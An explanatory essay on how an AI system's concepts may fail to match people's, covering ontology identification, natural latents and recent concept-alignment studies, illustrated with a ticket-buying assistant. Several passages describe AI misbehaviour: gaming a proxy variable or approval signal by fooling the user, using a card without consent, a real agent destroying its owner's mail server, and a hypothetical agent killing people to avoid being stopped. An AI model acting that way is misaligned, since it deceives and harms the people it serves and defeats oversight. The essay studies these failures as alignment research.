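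Abram Demski, whose earlier posts inspired the problem's name, later separated several difficulties that people tend to treat as one. The first is that people lack the brainpower to evaluate everything they care about. The second is that a system may have to aim at "whatever this person wants" before it has a full description of that. The third is that many goals fit the same behaviour. The last, which Demski takes to be Wentworth's main point, is that the person and the system may divide the world into different things. This mismatch could remain even if an AI modelled someone's beliefs and values perfectly.

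Demski's example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden cause, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI models all the links between the symptoms and has no variable for depression. It shouldn't then convince people that they are cured, or replace its own model with their cruder one.

Wentworth suggests translating between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and would have the AI use models that people believe track what they care about. Someone can trust a psychiatrist's judgement of depression over their own, and Ruth can trust a ticket inspector to know better than she does whether her ticket is valid. To rely on the assistant's estimate, she needs good reason to think it follows the truth. If the assistant only had to agree with her estimate, it could succeed by fooling her. Under Demski's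 proposal, Ruth decides what would count as a better account of "ticket", although a persuasive system might win her trust without deserving it.

One reader of Demski's post doubted that losing a concept is usually so serious, since someone who stops believing in ghosts will still want to protect their family. Demski in effect replied with a harder case, in which people are honest and don't murder relatives mainly to keep ancestral ghosts happy. If they stopped believing in ghosts, they would eventually settle on new reasons, but they might not trust their first reaction and would want help thinking it through.

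### What happens to a goal when the model changes

An *ontology* is the set of things that a model treats as existing. *Ontology identification* means finding what in a learned model corresponds to the things a goal mentions. The task comes up again whenever a system replaces its model with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that must keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects, its goal is no longer defined.

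One possible solution is to define the goal by what the agent senses, because its sensors stay the same. De Blanc rejects this because a signal is only a stand-in for the changes people want, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal. Ruth's saved confirmation page is one such stand-in.

De Blanc instead looks for a translation, φ, that gives each state in the new model a probability of matching each state in the old one. The new score is then an average of the old scores:

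U(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U(old state)

To find φ, a program also builds a translation in the other direction. It adjusts both translations until each model, after translation, predicts the other's movements and observations as well as possible.

The test case is a corridor. An agent believes that it has four squares, can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between, and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. This table shows the best translation from ten runs. The last column applies the same translation to a goal that de Blanc didn't test, standing in the old third square:

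| New square | Matching old square | Score for "right end" | Score for "third square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates exactly as most people would want. The other goal becomes "stand in the fourth square", which is right if the point was to be one step from the right end, but wrong if the point was to stand level with a doorway the agent can't see. The translation preserves a state's role in predictions but doesn't account for why anyone wanted that state.

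De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. It would probably work for Ruth's ticket when a barcode replaces paper, because both open the gate. It would help less with a goal such as "a pleasant journey", which has no such clear effect.

### Detail that a goal leaves out

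Even a variable that matches the person's own can leave out most of what they want. Someone who says "get some groceries" doesn't add "without robbing the neighbour", but the planners in the previous section treat an abstract step as the set of all concrete ways to achieve it, which includes robbery. Similarly, draining the dolphins' pool would achieve "pool clean", even though the dolphins need the water.

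Here are three ways an assistant might achieve "ticket bought", with invented numbers of inputs:

| Method | Ticket bought? | Inputs | What the variable leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the password and pay with Ruth's card | Yes | 100 | Nothing she would mind |
| Use her sister's card, saved in the browser | Yes | 40 | Her sister hasn't agreed |
| Accept the first fare on the page | Yes | 35 | It costs four times as much |

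A planner that minimises inputs takes the expensive fare. If Ruth adds a price limit, it uses her sister's card. She could rule that out too, but she is unlikely to think of every exception in advance.

Later actions can also change details while leaving the abstract variable the same. Suppose the assistant moves Ruth from the 10:15 to the 15:15 to save her five pounds. She may have needed to arrive by noon, but a system that checks only "has a ticket to York" records no harm, because that stays true after the change.

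Steiner suggests in *Hierarchical planning* that contexts learned from people could supply the missing common sense. An agent that searched every possible plan for "do good things" might find the easiest one that technically qualifies, then kill people to prevent them from stopping it. A context agent might instead go from "do good things" to choosing a cause, and from there to curing malaria. A commenter asked whether relying on familiar contexts means telling the agent not to think creatively. Steiner replied that the agent can still choose "design a new solution" as a step. That option is useful, but it brings back a wide search in which the missing details matter again.

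*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a real agent that filled in the details badly. When someone other than its owner asked it to keep a secret, it destroyed its own mail server, without considering that its owner would lose the use of the server too. It could have suggested that the person change their password.

### Why different learners might share concepts

People rarely have to spell out such details to each other, which suggests that they share many concepts. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that people, AI systems and perhaps even aliens will converge on many of the same concepts because those concepts are useful for predicting the world. Wentworth's example is the concept of a tree. Trees occur in many places, and examining one gives information about the others, so a very different mind would have reason to notice the pattern.

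*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points to several signs that different minds converge on similar concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what a new word could refer to. Researchers find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and can sometimes successfully merge parts of different networks.

They also prove when one observer can be certain that a concept will translate. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. It is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

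- *Mediation:* Λ explains everything the two parts have in common, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy:* either part is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container roughly meets both conditions. Someone can estimate the temperature from any small region of the gas, and once they know it, the details of one region give them almost no further information about a distant one.

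Suppose a second observer makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ using different latent variables, which also explain everything the two parts have in common. Any information the parts share must pass through those variables, including the information about Λ, since either part reveals Λ. The second observer's variables therefore determine Λ. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that without further assumptions no other kind of concept has this guarantee.

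The result is robust to small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. Anyone who sees the second batch of flips has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result, compared with 1 bit if the two answers were equally likely.

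The validity of Ruth's ticket is a promising candidate. Her account page and the station gate both reveal it, and it explains why they agree. An assistant that predicts both should have the information to work out whether the ticket is valid, even if it has no single variable for that. But the theorem doesn't show where in the assistant's model to look. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the observers still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents, and that some parts of the world have no natural latents.

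The theory has also had little testing on the concepts that matter most for human values. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a blog post from June 2026, criticises Wentworth and Lorell for returning repeatedly to examples such as gases, dogs and biased coins, and rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness. One commenter doubted that even "chair" is a natural concept, since stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another asked whether an ant trap is dishonest. It deceives ants, but most people apply "honest" only to communication, and a far more intelligent AI might not count its dealings with people as communication. A third argued that "honesty" already contains a judgement that the behaviour is good. If so, a learner that only predicts the world has less reason to draw the concept's boundary where people do.

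### How well models' concepts match people's

Recent studies find the closest agreement on concepts that refer to visible things. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compared the colours that people and vision-language models associate with words. For foods, animals and plants, the best models often matched people's choices at least as consistently as other people did. Like people, they also associated bananas and pumpkins with more vivid colours than the real objects have. Their choices differed sharply from people's for words such as "danger", "hope" and "feminism". The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict this pattern if physical objects have natural latents and cultural associations mostly don't.

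Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested abstract concepts more thoroughly. They gave 21 language models 293 nouns, such as "justice", and asked for the properties or situations that came to mind. They sorted the answers into four kinds: physical experience, emotions and inner states, social context, and word associations. The estimated correlation between different groups of people was 0.97, but no model's answers correlated with people's above about 0.38, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.30. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. Larger models did no better, and a second experiment with 235 other abstract words produced almost the same gap.

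The models' answers were much more like each other's than like people's. This weakens one argument for the hypothesis, because networks that converge with one another may just have trained on similar text rather than converged on human concepts.

But the experiment measured what comes to mind first, not what a word covers. When Chlapanis and colleagues had models rate words directly on qualities such as colour, the best model's correlation with people was within about 0.1 of the correlation between people, and larger models did better. The models evidently contain much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do when they answer freely. Ruth's assistant could similarly report, if asked, that late trains make people anxious, but not take this into account when choosing a connection.

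Other tests examine the boundaries of a concept. In *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) asked questions such as "Is an olive a vehicle?", which models are unlikely to have seen in training. Some models classified "words" as vehicles and clothing, and counted things as weapons that people did not. Rane and colleagues also showed that such mistakes lead to problematic behaviour in later tasks. Easier questions can miss these mistakes. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that an exam written for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do. Such an exam would probably leave out the question about olives, because hardly anyone who can explain what a vehicle is would get it wrong.

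Training can narrow some of these gaps. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) used recordings of brain activity to train image models. The models then had to pick the least related of three pictures, where guessing would match people's choice a third of the time. The match rose from 43.7 to 49.9 per cent, a real improvement that still leaves the models' concepts far from people's.

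### What happens when a planner optimises for a concept

All of these studies test whether a system understands a concept in examples that researchers chose. Good results on ordinary examples are weak evidence that the concept keeps its meaning when a planner optimises for it.

Suppose 1,000 plans make the assistant's "ticket bought" variable true, and 999 of them really buy a ticket. The other reaches a confirmation page without completing the payment. Because it skips a step, this faulty plan is the shortest, and a planner that prefers short plans will choose it every time. More accurate estimates of each plan's length wouldn't help, because the error is in what the variable counts as success.

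Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for such errors in four image classifiers trained to give the same answer despite tiny changes to a picture. On ordinary photographs, these classifiers chose the right label out of 1,000 between 71 and 80 per cent of the time. The researchers took two classifiers at a time and used an image generator to search for pictures that one would confidently label, say, a lion and the other a race car. They made 1,008 pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

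Each classifier agreed with people 49 to 51 per cent of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86 per cent of the time. Even when all ten people who saw a picture agreed, the classifiers did no better than chance.

The average across classifiers was bound to be about 50 per cent, because the two classifiers always disagreed and people had to side with one of them. One classifier could still have matched people around 86 per cent of the time while the others did worse, but none did. This limitation doesn't apply to the results for 17 other classifiers, which played no part in the search. Those classifiers agreed with individual people 67 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. Classifiers that were better at resisting tiny changes did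 not match people any better.

These classifiers are much simpler than a system that models Ruth's life, and the researchers searched for disagreements, whereas a planner would search for success. The study still shows that a concept can work well on ordinary cases but differ from the human one on exceptions that a search finds. The 17 classifiers agreed with each other only 67 per cent of the time, so comparing several models, as Steiner suggests, would have exposed many of the doubtful pictures.

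A system can also understand a concept without aiming for it. Suppose the assistant learns from Ruth's approval, and she approves whenever she sees a confirmation page. Getting her a valid ticket and getting her to see a confirmation page then receive the same approval, unless she later finds out that a ticket was fake. Demski points out that feedback on outputs alone can't distinguish a system that has learned the intended concept from one that has learned to model the feedback. The assistant might answer every question about tickets correctly and still aim to show Ruth a confirmation page rather than get her a valid ticket.

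Researchers could test the claim about planning by having an assistant search through ten plans for getting a ticket, then 1,000, then 100,000, and checking each time whether the plan it chooses still delivers what the person meant. If success falls as the search grows, the assistant's concept fails under optimisation, however well the assistant explains it. The volunteers would have to try their tickets at the station gate, because they can't tell a valid ticket from a good fake on the screen.
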